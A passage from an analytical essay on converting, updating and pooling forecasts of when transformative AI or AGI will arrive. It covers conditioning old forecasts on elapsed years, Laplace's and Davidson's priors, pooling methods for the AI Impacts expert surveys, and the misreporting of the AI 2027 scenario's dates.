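By the start of 2027, more than a third of Karnofsky's first window will be over. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by then, the probability he gave to the elapsed years has to come out of the forecast, so his 10% by 2036 no longer applies to the remaining years.

### Removing the years that have passed

The update takes two steps. Subtract the probability that the forecaster gave to the years now past, then divide what remains in each period by the total that remains. If F(*t*) is the old cumulative probability by date *t*, and *s* is the present date:

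updated probability by *t* = (F(*t*) − F(*s*)) / (1 − F(*s*))

The new median is the date at which the old curve reaches 50% plus half of the probability removed.

If Karnofsky's 10% probability is spread evenly over the fifteen years from 2021 to 2036, the first six years hold 10 × 6/15, or 4 percentage points. If transformative AI has not arrived by 2027, those 4 points are removed and 96 of the original 100 remain. The updated figures are not Karnofsky's.

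| | Stated in 2021 | Calculation | At the start of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2036 | 10% | (10 − 4)/96 | 6.25% |
| By 2060 | 50% | (50 − 4)/96 | 47.9% |
| By 2100 | 66.7% | (66.7 − 4)/96 | 65.3% |
| Later or never | 33.3% | 33.3/96 | 34.7% |

The forecaster's new median is the date by which he previously gave a 52% chance of arrival. His original cumulative probability rises by only 0.42 percentage points a year after 2060, so going from 50% to 52% takes 4.8 years and the median moves to about 2065.

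The result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the probability is spread evenly across the window. This probably removes too much, because someone who expects the yearly chance to grow assigns less probability to the earliest years. If the yearly chance rises steadily from zero until 2036, the update removes 1.7 points, leaving 8.5% by 2036 and a median of about 2062. The log-normal curve with a share for "never" removes only 0.3 points and leaves the median at 2060. The second assumption is that "more than 10%" means 10%. If Karnofsky had 20% in mind, an even spread would remove 8 points, leaving 13% by 2036 and a median of about 2070.

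These results show what his 2021 forecast implies if the only news since then is that transformative AI hasn't arrived. They ignore everything else that has happened in AI and are not his present view. A newer statement from the forecaster should always replace this kind of calculation. One obvious place to look is 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, after he had joined Anthropic, but its summary gives no new arrival dates. The summary reports that he puts roughly even odds on things going well even if humanity remains reckless, which is a probability about how AGI turns out, not when it arrives. Until a newer window turns up, anyone quoting the updated figures should label them "2021 forecast".

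### When the early years carry much of the probability

Scott Alexander gives 25% to AGI by the end of 2027, so his forecast will change much faster as years pass without it. If 2027 ends without AGI and we learn nothing else, his new median is the date by which he originally gave AGI a 62.5% chance. Spreading the probability evenly between his 50% date (the end of 2034) and his 75% date (the end of 2045) puts the new median in mid-2040, five and a half years later than his stated one. Assuming a constant yearly chance between those dates instead makes the shift about four and a half years. His probability of AGI by the end of 2034 falls from 50% to one third (25/75).

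"Nothing else is learned" is a strong assumption in his case. In the Astral Codex Ten post, he bases his early dates mainly on a trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and he expects the trend to reach human level near the early end of his range. By the end of 2027, he will know whether the trend has held. If it has, and AI is just short of his threshold, he would have little reason to move his median to 2040. If the trend stalled in 2026, he might move his median past 2040.

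His forecast excludes an international pause. If one took up most of 2027, this update would not apply, because the absence of AGI would then be weak evidence of how hard AGI is to build.

### How fast the median moves

A short calculation explains why about 18 months without arrival move Alexander's median further than six years move Karnofsky's. Suppose that 100 points remain and the yearly chance is now *a*%. A year without arrival removes *a* points, so the median has to move past another *a*/2 points. Only 50 points remain at the median date, so a yearly chance of *b*% there amounts to *b*/2 points a year. Covering *a*/2 points at that speed takes *a*/*b* years. For small changes, therefore:

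years the median moves per year without arrival = yearly chance now / yearly chance at the median date

Karnofsky's two yearly chances are about 0.67% and 0.83% if the probability is spread evenly within each period, so his median moves 0.8 years later for each year that passes without arrival. Alexander's are about 16% and 4.5%, so his median moves about 3.5 years later for each such year.

Under each of the four rules for extending a single window, the same ratio, the yearly chance now divided by the yearly chance at the median, determines how far the median date moves with each year that passes without arrival. Under a constant yearly chance the ratio is 1, so the median date moves one year per year and stays the same distance away. Under the falling rule, the yearly chance at the median is half of what it is now, so the median date moves two years per year. Under an even spread, it moves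 half a year per year. Under the rising rule, it moves less than a year per year, and at first hardly at all.

The table shows how each rule updates a 2020 forecast at the start of 2030. The forecast was made at the start of 2020, with a median 20 years away. Under the rising rule, the new median is √(20² + 10²) ≈ 22.4 years after the original forecast.

| Rule | Median in 2020 | Median in 2030 | Chance for 2020–2030, seen from 2020 | Chance for 2030–2040, seen from 2030 |
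|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 2040 | 2042 | 16% | 41% |
| Even spread | 2040 | 2045 | 25% | 33% |
| Constant | 2040 | 2050 | 29% | 29% |
| Falling | 2040 | 2060 | 33% | 25% |

The median can move later even as arrival in the coming decade becomes more likely, as happens in the first two rows. The remaining wait gets longer only under the falling rule.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The falling rule follows from Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, a classic way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened before. Laplace assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first trial all values from 0% to 100% are equally likely. Under these assumptions, after *N* failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(*N* + 2).

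With a wait, it isn't obvious what counts as a trial. In Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, two seismologists study a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and finds a 2/3 chance of no earthquake in the next decade. The other counts ten yearly trials and finds 11/21, or 52%. The solution is to make the trials ever shorter:

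1. Divide the *T* years so far into *N* equal trials, all failures. The next trial fails with probability (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2), the one after that with probability (*N* + 2)/(*N* + 3), and so on.
2. The next *t* years contain *Nt*/*T* trials. When these fractions are multiplied together, everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator, which leaves (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 1 + *Nt*/*T*).
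3. As *N* grows, the 1s stop mattering, and the result approaches *N*/(*N* + *Nt*/*T*), which is *T*/(*T* + *t*).

After *T* years without arrival, the chance of no arrival in the next *t* years is therefore *T*/(*T* + *t*). This is the falling rule with *k* = *T*, so the median remaining wait always equals the wait so far.

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) applied the yearly version to AGI. He counted 64 failed years between the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, the usual starting date for AI research, and the end of 2020, and got a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. The continuous formula gives the same probability, 16/(64 + 16), and a median of about 2085. By the start of 2027, after 70 failed years, the median is about 2097, so six more years of waiting move it twelve years later.

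Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule works poorly when there are good reasons to expect a long wait, because it assigns low probability to very low rates of success. It also works poorly when the record is much shorter than the period being forecast. And since *T*/(*T* + *t*) falls to zero as *t* grows, the rule assigns zero probability to the event never happening.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

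For Davidson, the trouble with Laplace's rule is where it starts. Applied in 1956, it would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. His report keeps the idea of counting failures but lets the user choose four inputs:

- The **first-trial probability** is the chance of success on the very first trial. Laplace's rule fixes it at 50%.
- The **number of virtual successes** controls how quickly failures lower that chance. With half a virtual success instead of one, each failure counts double.
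- The **start time** is when failures begin to count, usually 1956.
- The **trial definition** is what counts as one attempt: a calendar year, or a given percentage increase in either the total research done or the computing power used to develop the largest AI systems.

With a first-trial probability of 1/*N* and one virtual success, the chance of success on the next trial after *n* failures is 1/(*N* + *n*). Davidson prefers a first-trial probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 per year, with 1 in 300 as his central choice. Choosing 1 in 300 is almost the same as adding 300 imaginary years of failure to the record. After 64 failed years, the yearly chance is then 1 in 364, compared with 1 in 66 under Laplace's rule. This gives about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 and a median in the 2380s, though the median is not Davidson's own figure.

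He bases the range on comparisons with other technologies, though he considers all of these arguments fairly weak. One comparison uses 11 ambitious scientific and technical advances, which took a median of 75 years. With his central first-trial probabilities, defining trials by research effort raises the 4% to 8%, and defining them by computing power raises it to 15%, because both were growing quickly and so each year contained more trials.

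His final estimate is a weighted average of these versions, with some weight on AGI being impossible. He then shifts weight away from the versions that gave the highest probability of success before 2021.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability (per year) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 100 |
| Start time | 1956 | 1956 (weight 85%) or 2000 (15%) | 2000 (weight 80%) or 1956 (20%) |
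| Starting chance that AGI can't be built | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

None of the three settings reaches 50% by 2100. The central one is the semi-informative forecast that Karnofsky listed beside his own.

All of these figures assume that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2020, so they need the same update as any other old forecast. Removing six of the sixteen years to the end of 2036 lowers the central 8% to about 5%, whether the probability is spread evenly or follows the falling rule. A proper rerun would also replace Davidson's forecasts of research effort and computing power with what actually happened.

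In 2021, Davidson thought his near-term probabilities were too high because they left out how close AI seemed to be to AGI, and the best systems were nowhere near it. Alexander's 25% by the end of 2027, which he bases largely on recent progress, suggests that the same omission now makes them too low. Davidson's report is still useful against the argument that decades of failure make it very unlikely that AGI will arrive soon. On its model, a probability much below 5% by 2036 has to come mainly from a belief that AGI was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

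### Why a predictable drift is not a mistake

A rational forecaster can't expect a probability to move in a known direction, because a forecaster who knew that next year's figure would be lower should lower today's figure. Yet the forecaster knows in advance that every year without arrival moves the median later.

The expected probability has to include the cases in which transformative AI arrives. If Karnofsky had spread his 10% evenly over the years from 2021 to 2036, he would have given a 4% chance of arrival by the start of 2027, which would raise his probability for 2036 to 100%, and a 96% chance of no arrival by then, which would lower it to 6.25%. The unlikely large rise offsets the likely small fall, so the average is 0.04 × 100% + 0.96 × 6.25% = 10%, the probability he started with.

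This balance holds for probabilities but not necessarily for medians. If AGI arrives before 2028, Alexander's "median" becomes the actual date, which averages early 2027 if the probability is spread evenly over that period. Otherwise, his median becomes mid-2040. Weighting these dates by 25% and 75% gives early 2037, about two years later than his current median. Once AGI has arrived, the date is known, so the average of all the final "medians" is the mean of the original forecast. If a forecast has a long late tail, its mean is later than its median, so the forecaster should expect the median to move later, even after counting the cases in which AGI arrives early.

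So a forecaster who keeps the same median as years pass without arrival has changed their mind. In about 2011, Shane Legg gave a median of 2028, with a 10% chance by 2018 and 90% by 2050, and he still gives a 50% chance by 2028. If his original probability is spread evenly between those dates, 38% of it fell before the start of 2026, and ruling out those years would by itself have moved his median to about 2039. If he means the same milestone now as then, other evidence since 2011 has made his median roughly a decade earlier than it would otherwise be.

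## Combining several people's forecasts

The median of a combined forecast can move by decades depending on how an analyst pools the individual forecasts and how the original questions were worded.

### Averaging dates and averaging probabilities

Suppose one forecaster's median is 4 years away, another's is 34 years away, and both assume a constant yearly chance of arrival. The average of their medians is 19 years. But by then the first forecaster's cumulative probability is 96% and the second's is 32%, which average to 64%.

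The average passes 50% much earlier. After *t* years, the two chances of no arrival are 2^(−*t*/4) and 2^(−*t*/34), so the pooled median is the date at which

(2^(−*t*/4) + 2^(−*t*/34)) / 2 = 0.5

The answer is about 9.8 years, when the first forecaster is at 82% and the second at 18%.

Averaging the probabilities is like tossing a coin to decide which forecaster to believe. The forecaster who expects arrival soon supplies most of the probability in the first decade. Averaging the medians gives much more influence to whoever names the latest date. If the second forecaster's median were 340 years away, the average of the medians would rise from 19 years to 172, while the pooled median would rise only from 9.8 years to 18.9.

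### Means, medians and odds

The mean is not the only way to combine the probabilities at each date. In his reanalysis of the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, Adamczewski discusses three methods:

- The **mean of probabilities** adds up everyone's cumulative probabilities and divides by the number of people.
- The **median of probabilities** takes the middle person's figure.
- The **geometric mean of odds** turns each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the odds of all *n* people together and takes the *n*th root. The result, *o*, becomes a probability again as *o*/(1 + *o*).

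With two forecasters, all three methods give the same pooled median. The median of two numbers is their mean, so those two methods always agree. The mean is 50% only when the two probabilities add up to 100%, as 82% and 18% do. Their odds are then about 4.5 and 1/4.5, so the geometric mean of the odds is 1, which is also a probability of 50%.

A third forecaster, with a constant yearly chance and a median 100 years away, separates the methods.

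| Method | Pooled median |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 17.2 years |
| Mean of probabilities | 22.9 years |
| Median of probabilities | 34 years |
| Average of the three medians | 46 years |

After 17.2 years, the three forecasters' probabilities are 95%, 30% and 11%. Their mean is 45%, but the odds method has already reached 50% because it gives extra weight to the 95%, the most extreme of the three.

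Extremely low forecasts pull down the geometric mean of odds much more than the mean. Adamczewski compares a pair of forecasts of 1% and 10% with a pair of 0.1% and 10%. The mean is 5.5% for the first pair and 5.05% for the second, while the geometric mean of odds falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%. That larger drop is attractive if the person who said 0.1% had good reasons for not saying 1%, but the mean is safer if they were just overconfident.

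The odds method cannot handle answers of 0% or 100%. A probability of 0% has odds of zero, so one such answer makes the whole product zero. An answer of 100% has infinite odds and makes the pooled forecast 100%. If one person says 0% and another says 100%, the result is undefined. Many respondents to the 2023 survey gave these answers, and many of the curves fitted to other people's answers come so close to 0% or 100% that a computer rounds them to those values.

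One fix is to replace every extreme answer with a less extreme one, but the result depends on the replacement. If one person says 0% and another says 10%, replacing the 0% with 1% gives a combined forecast of 3.2%. Replacing it with 0.1% gives 1.0%, and replacing it with 0.01% gives 0.3%. Adamczewski found that the odds method roughly matched the mean of probabilities for this survey when he raised all probabilities below 10% to 10% and lowered all those above 90% to 90%. He considers that too drastic, since half of the respondents had been asked for their 10% and 90% dates.

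The median of probabilities avoids these problems. With an odd number of forecasters, the pooled curve reaches 50% when the middle forecaster's own curve does, so an analyst who only wants the pooled median can take the middle one of the forecasters' medians without drawing any curves. However, the pooled median doesn't reflect how far the other medians are from the middle one. In the example above, it would still be 34 years if the most optimistic forecaster expected arrival next month.

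Adamczewski prefers the median because it gives the same curve whether the analyst pools the probabilities at each year or the years at each probability. He thinks this is probably a theorem but has no proof, and asks readers for a counterexample. The two methods agree for any odd number of smoothly rising curves but can disagree for an even number. For the first two forecasters, the median of their probabilities reaches 50% after 9.8 years, while the median of their 50% dates is 19 years. In a survey of hundreds of people, the two middle answers are usually so close that the difference doesn't matter.

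Taking the mean of the years, by contrast, does not work for survey data. Respondents to the 2023 survey were asked when full automation of labor (FAOL) would have a 50% chance. Their median answer was 70 years, but their mean answer was about 784,000 years because a few people had typed enormous numbers.

### Pooling old forecasts

If years have passed since the forecasts were made, the order of updating and pooling matters. Consider the two forecasters with medians of 4 and 34 years, after ten years without arrival. Each assumes a constant yearly chance of arrival, so their updated medians are still 4 and 34 years away. Pooling the updated forecasts with equal weights gives a joint median 9.8 years away, the same number of years as a decade earlier.

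That cannot be right, because the first forecaster gave an 82% chance of arrival within those ten years and the second only 18%, so the decade without arrival is evidence against the first forecaster. Pooling the original curves and then conditioning on no arrival in those ten years puts the joint median 24.6 years away.

An analyst who has already updated each person's curve can get the same answer by weighting the curves in proportion to the probability each person gave to AI not having arrived by now. Here the weights are about 18% and 82%. Without these weights, a pool of old forecasts gives too much influence to the people who expected AI earliest and were wrong.

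### Asking for a year or for a probability

A pooled forecast also keeps any distortion caused by the questions people answered. The 2023 survey was designed to measure one such distortion. Grace and colleagues tried to survey everyone they could contact who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues. They wrote to about 20,000 people, and 15% took part, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

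The researchers randomly assigned each person to either fixed-years or fixed-probabilities questions throughout the survey. The two groups should therefore have held much the same views, so any large difference between their answers must come from the wording.

The table shows the median answers for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and FAOL, as AI Impacts reports them before any curve-fitting.

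| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

Respondents asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance of having arrived typically said in 20 years. Those asked how likely it was to arrive within 20 years typically said 30%, and they gave 50% only for 40 years. For full automation of labor (FAOL), respondents asked for a date put the 50% chance at 70 years, while those asked for a probability gave 10% at 50 years.

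Grace and colleagues found the same difference after fitting and pooling the curves. The HLMI median was 17 years away for the fixed-probabilities group and 34 years away for the fixed-years group. The fixed-years questions also produced later forecasts in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The effect also appears for less distant milestones, such as automation of the job of retail salesperson. Respondents who were asked about 2043 typically gave a 50% chance of automation by then, whereas about 85% of those asked when the chance would reach 50% named 2043 or earlier.

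One plausible cause is that a fixed-probabilities question makes everyone name a date by which they would be 90% sure, even if they doubt the milestone will ever arrive, whereas a fixed-years question lets the same person answer 5% for the last year. Respondents may also take the numbers in the question as hints about what a normal answer looks like. The survey results alone can't separate these explanations.

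The 26 years between Karnofsky's median and Scott Alexander's may therefore be partly due to the different forms of their statements. Halving Karnofsky's wait to correct for this would be a mistake, because the factor of two comes from busy people answering a short survey, and he had spent months on the question. Anyone converting a forecast who can reach the forecaster should ask the question in both forms and check whether the answers fit on one curve.

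### Which wording is more accurate

Nobody can yet score the two groups' HLMI forecasts, but the survey's narrower tasks allow an earlier test, because the pooled forecasts gave 33 of its 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. Scoring the forecasts for these tasks separately by wording would show which group did better in the short term, though the same wording might not be better for a milestone decades away.

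Some indirect evidence supports the earlier dates. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the progress needed for human-level performance in their own area had happened since they began working in it. Projecting that progress forward at a constant rate gave a median of 19 years, close to the 17 years from the fixed-probabilities questions.

But this is weak support, because the projection comes from the opinions of the same people. It also concerns a single area, while HLMI requires machines to outperform people at every task, so HLMI should take longer. On the other hand, the projection leaves out acceleration, and 60% of respondents said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there.

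Grace and colleagues combine the two groups, which puts the HLMI median 24 years away, in 2047. This is a reasonable compromise when neither wording has a proven advantage. But the uncertainty from the wording is much larger than the sampling error usually reported with such a figure, so 2047 is better treated as the middle of a range that spans at least 2040 to 2057.

### The headline results and an alternative

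The published medians of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL come from fitting gamma curves and taking the mean of the probabilities. Adamczewski instead proposes a single forecast that combines the answers about both milestones, uses his flexible curves, and takes the median of the probabilities.

| Forecast | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, earlier method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, earlier method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
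| HLMI and FAOL combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The table uses his own run of the earlier method, which puts the FAOL median six years before the published one.)

The combined forecast reaches 80% seven years before the forecast for HLMI alone, even though half of its weight comes from answers about FAOL, which are much later. This happens because doubters affect the mean and the median differently. The mean cannot reach 80% while more than a fifth of respondents are still close to 0%, but the median can because it depends only on the middle respondent.

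Adamczewski saw the same pattern for every milestone he plotted. The median starts below the mean, overtakes it later, and always gives a more concentrated forecast.

The year 2843 is an extreme result of the same effect. For 2080 and 2100, respondents' FAOL curves split into one large group near 0% and another near 100%. By 2500, most curves are close to 100%, but a sizeable minority are still far below it and lower the mean.

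The exact year also depends on how the fitted curves behave centuries after the last date in the survey. If someone gives FAOL a 2% chance within 20 years and a 10% chance within 50, a Weibull curve through those two points reaches 80% in about 2250. If the average yearly chance over the 50 years continued instead, the probability would reach 80% in about 2790. Neither date comes from the survey. Quoting 2843 as a date that AI researchers gave would be misleading, because it also relies on extrapolation.

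Adamczewski has high confidence in one of his changes, the flexible curves. He rates the effect of another, median pooling, as high but his confidence in it as "very low", and he calls the mean of probabilities a reasonable option.

His doubt is justified. The middle half of respondents gave anything from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048, and from 25% to 100% for automation by 2103. The median forecast goes from 20% to 80% in 55 years, a range narrow enough that it could easily be mistaken for agreement among experts. He recommends publishing the middle-half ranges next to the pooled forecast, and he is more sure of this than of any other change he proposes.

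### Should HLMI and FAOL share one forecast?

The best argument for combining the two milestones is that they are nearly the same event. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation. Consistent respondents would therefore place FAOL no later than HLMI or very soon after it. On this view, the 69-year gap measures how sensitive people are to wording, and the analyst should average over it. Grace and colleagues already do this with the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, as Adamczewski points out.

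He also argues that reporting the results separately leads to selective quotation. Of 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, seven reported a date for at least one of the two milestones. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. A reader of those six articles would think that AI researchers expect full automation around 2047, without learning that a nearly identical question produced a date in the next century.

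There are good reasons not to combine the two questions, though. They came with different assumptions and in different contexts, and respondents may have understood the milestones as different events. If so, 2073 is not the median for either event and cannot be compared with other forecasts of either.

The combined date also depends on how much weight each milestone gets, and no fact about AI determines which weighting is correct. Adamczewski gives them equal weight by resampling the FAOL answers. Without that step, the HLMI answers would make up 69% of the total (1,714 out of 2,488), and the combined median would be earlier.

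When converting forecasts, it is better to keep the two milestones separate and always quote both dates. Someone doing a conversion usually wants to compare forecasts of a single defined milestone, which a blend makes impossible. Quoting both dates also prevents selective quotation as well as blending does.

A report should quote the definitions along with the dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites the 69-year gap as a framing effect but defines HLMI as carrying out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is the easier milestone from Müller and Bostrom's survey. With that definition, a long gap before full automation would be unsurprising, so the reader would not see why it needs explaining.

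### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio, invitations went to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at the same six venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis used 1,580 responses after removing people invited by mistake. The pooled medians for both milestones were again earlier than in the previous survey.

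| Survey | HLMI median | FAOL median | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(Portfolio gives 2059 for HLMI in 2022, one year earlier than Grace and colleagues do.)

The HLMI median barely moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved 18 years earlier over the next two surveys. The questions stayed almost identical, so most of this shift is probably a real change of opinion. The FAOL median moved 28 years later before it moved earlier, so comparing just two surveys is not a reliable way to judge its trend.

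Portfolio gives no details of how the new survey fitted or pooled its answers. The method may have changed, because AI Impacts had planned to use Adamczewski's code for later surveys, and that code can run either the earlier method or his own. He found that the two methods gave very similar medians for the 2023 answers when he kept HLMI and FAOL separate, so a change of method is unlikely to explain much of the move from 2047 to 2042. It could have a large effect on the 20% and 80% dates, so a sound comparison of those dates across the two surveys requires checking the method first.

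Changes in who answers could also affect the results. According to AI Impacts, researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average in 2023. They expected HLMI earlier than others did, so a fully representative sample of authors would probably have given a slightly earlier median.

The 2024 survey probably also underrepresents the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less and less at the venues it sampled. Its answers were more than 18 months old when published, so anyone using the 2042 median to represent AI researchers' views as of late 2026 should label it "December 2024".

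## Checking and reporting the result

A converted forecast can look plausible and still contain a mistake. Five questions, asked in this order, catch most of them:

1. Do the probabilities add up to 100%, with the residual probability included?
2. Does the curve return the points that the forecaster stated?
3. Would the forecaster accept the yearly chances that the curve implies?
4. Does the median survive a change of rule?
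5. Are the milestone and the conditions the same as in the statement?

### What each check catches

Checking that the probabilities for all periods add up to 100% catches mistakes with cumulative figures. Karnofsky's 10%, 50% and two-thirds add up to 127% if entered as separate periods. Updating his forecast to the start of 2027 removes 4 percentage points, so the total is 96% if the analyst forgets to divide by 0.96. The correct figures are 6.25% up to 2036, 41.7% from 2036 to 2060, 17.4% from 2060 to 2100 and 34.7% for later or never. Leaving out the probability of later or never is the most harmful mistake, because some software will rescale the other probabilities to total 100%. That would move Karnofsky's original median from 2060 to 2050.

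An analyst can check the stated points by undoing any update to the forecast, reading the curve at each of the forecaster's dates, and printing the results beside the original figures. For Karnofsky's 2036 figure, 6.25% × 0.96 plus 4 points recovers his 10%. This check catches curves that depart from the forecaster's stated figures, such as the log-normal that gives Karnofsky 83% by 2100. In his survey reanalysis for AI Impacts, Tom Adamczewski allows such departures when there is a strong theoretical reason to use a particular family of curves. For example, an analyst who believes that a quantity is the sum of many small independent contributions might use a normal curve even if the answers don't fit it. Adamczewski knows of no such reason for the survey's AI forecasts.

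A curve can pass through every stated point and still imply something odd between them. The easiest way to notice is to calculate the chance it gives each year and ask the forecaster whether those chances seem right. For example, spreading Karnofsky's probability evenly within each period makes the yearly chance drop suddenly after 2060, which he would surely reject.

The fourth check is to recalculate the median under each of the four rules for extending a single window. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" (TED-AI), meaning AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. The range probably reflects differences between the authors. The window is 1.14 years long. The medians below are not the authors' own.

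| Rule | Median if 35% before 2028 | Median if 65% before 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | April 2028 | October 2027 |
| Even spread | June 2028 | September 2027 |
| Constant | September 2028 | August 2027 |
| Falling | December 2028 | June 2027 |

Changing the rule moves the median by about eight months at 35% and four months at 65%, while moving across the authors' range can shift it by a year and a half. Anyone reporting this forecast therefore needs to say whose probability they used, and the choice of rule is a minor detail. Karnofsky's "10% by 2036" fails the same check on its own, because its median could be anywhere from 2060 to 2156.

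Finally, checking the original statement can reveal that a date has been attached to a different event. The November update also forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" (SAR), roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes Lifland as saying that his SAR median has moved from about 2030 to 2027. Comparing the new 2027 date with his January 2026 median for AGI, which was January 2035, would give a shift of more than seven years, but his SAR median moved by only about three.

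The same blog post lists other events that people may mean by "timelines", including AI taking over AI research, a visible AI takeover and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. It is just as easy to leave out a forecast's conditions. The SAR forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and omitting that assumption makes the claim stronger than the original.

### The confusion over AI 2027

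*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, shows how comparing a mode with a median can mislead. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explained that Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly speeds up its own development, had already moved from 2027 to 2028. The team kept the story in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's modal year and changing it would have been annoying. Other authors had later medians. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", which means there is about a 20% chance that events move at least that fast.

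At the end of 2025, the team released a new forecasting model, and several newspapers reported that the authors had delayed their prediction. AI Futures Project replied with a list of errors:

- The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the authors had been confident about 2027.
- The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old modal year with a date from the new model. The Washington Post also compared it with Kokotajlo's new medians.
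- The same four outlets treated the default date on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, although it used Lifland's estimates.

Kokotajlo's AGI median in January 2026 was December 2030. The table separates the real change from the apparent one, treating a year given without a month as the middle of that year. The delays are not Kokotajlo's own figures, and the new modal year is the one Toby Ord reported in 2026.

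| Comparison | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old mode with new median | 2027 | December 2030 | about 3.5 years |
| Old median with new median | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2.5 years |
| Old mode with new mode | 2027 | 2028 | about 1 year |

Kokotajlo did change his mind, by about two and a half years at the median. The other year of the apparent shift came from switching statistics. Some of the two and a half years may also come from a change in milestone, since the 2025 figures were for the intelligence explosion and the 2026 figures were for AGI.

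Mixing up the two forecasters could add a much larger error. Lifland said the model's date for AGI was about a year and a half later than his own median of January 2035, which makes it mid-2036. A reader who mistook that date for Kokotajlo's forecast and compared it with 2027 would find a delay of about nine years.

The model had changed too. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model, largely because they assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before that point. A forecaster's own median can differ from the model's. In April 2025, the two versions of the old model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he allowed for the model being wrong.

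The authors are partly to blame. They admit that they did not report their old medians or their new mode very prominently, and readers were always likely to take a scenario with a year in its title as a prediction for that year. In comments on the correction, AI Futures Project said it had written to every outlet and that the only one to reply denied any error.

Kokotajlo's forecast has since moved earlier again. In August 2026 he gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November he and his co-authors all thought it would "likely" arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. If "likely" means more than 50%, his SAR median is now at least a year earlier than in August. He also wrote that the intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 "after all". This is a stronger claim than he made in April 2025, when 2027 was only his most likely year and his median was 2028.

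The main reason for the change was a report by the research group METR, which estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it considered proprietary. thezvi agrees with the direction of the update but still puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

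### Median parameters and median dates

AI Futures Project also distinguishes between a model's median date and the date it gives with every parameter at its median. A parameter is a number the user has to estimate, such as how fast a trend is growing. To find the median date, modellers run the model many times, each time drawing a value for each parameter from its range, and take the middle date. Setting every parameter to its median takes only one run but can give a different date.

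Suppose AGI requires two consecutive stages, and each independently has an equal chance of taking 1, 2 or 9 years.

- With both stages at their median, the wait is 2 + 2 = **4 years**.
- The nine possible waits are 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 18 years, so the median wait is **10 years**.

Each stage has a one-in-three chance of taking nine years, but the chance that at least one does is five in nine. A single run with median parameters includes no nine-year stage.

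The gap is sometimes smaller. One of the simple models that Lifland and colleagues used in November gives July or September 2027 for SAR, depending on whether it includes uncertainty about its parameters. The choice of model mattered more, since their other simple models gave dates from late 2027 to mid-2028.

Scenarios have a similar problem if their authors repeatedly choose the most likely next event. In the discussion *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, one of the scenario's authors says that the scenario was faster than the team's medians but close to most of their modes. A commenter objects that choosing the most likely next event each time gives too early a date when delays can be much longer than usual but not much shorter.

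The objection is sound, because the most likely durations of the stages may not add up to the most likely total. If each of two independent stages has a 40% chance of taking one year, a 35% chance of two and a 25% chance of nine, the most likely durations add up to two years. But the most likely total is three years, with a probability of 28% (2 × 0.40 × 0.35) against 16% for two years. A date from a scenario therefore may not even be the author's modal year, and a converter should check whether the author states that year separately.

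### One date or two

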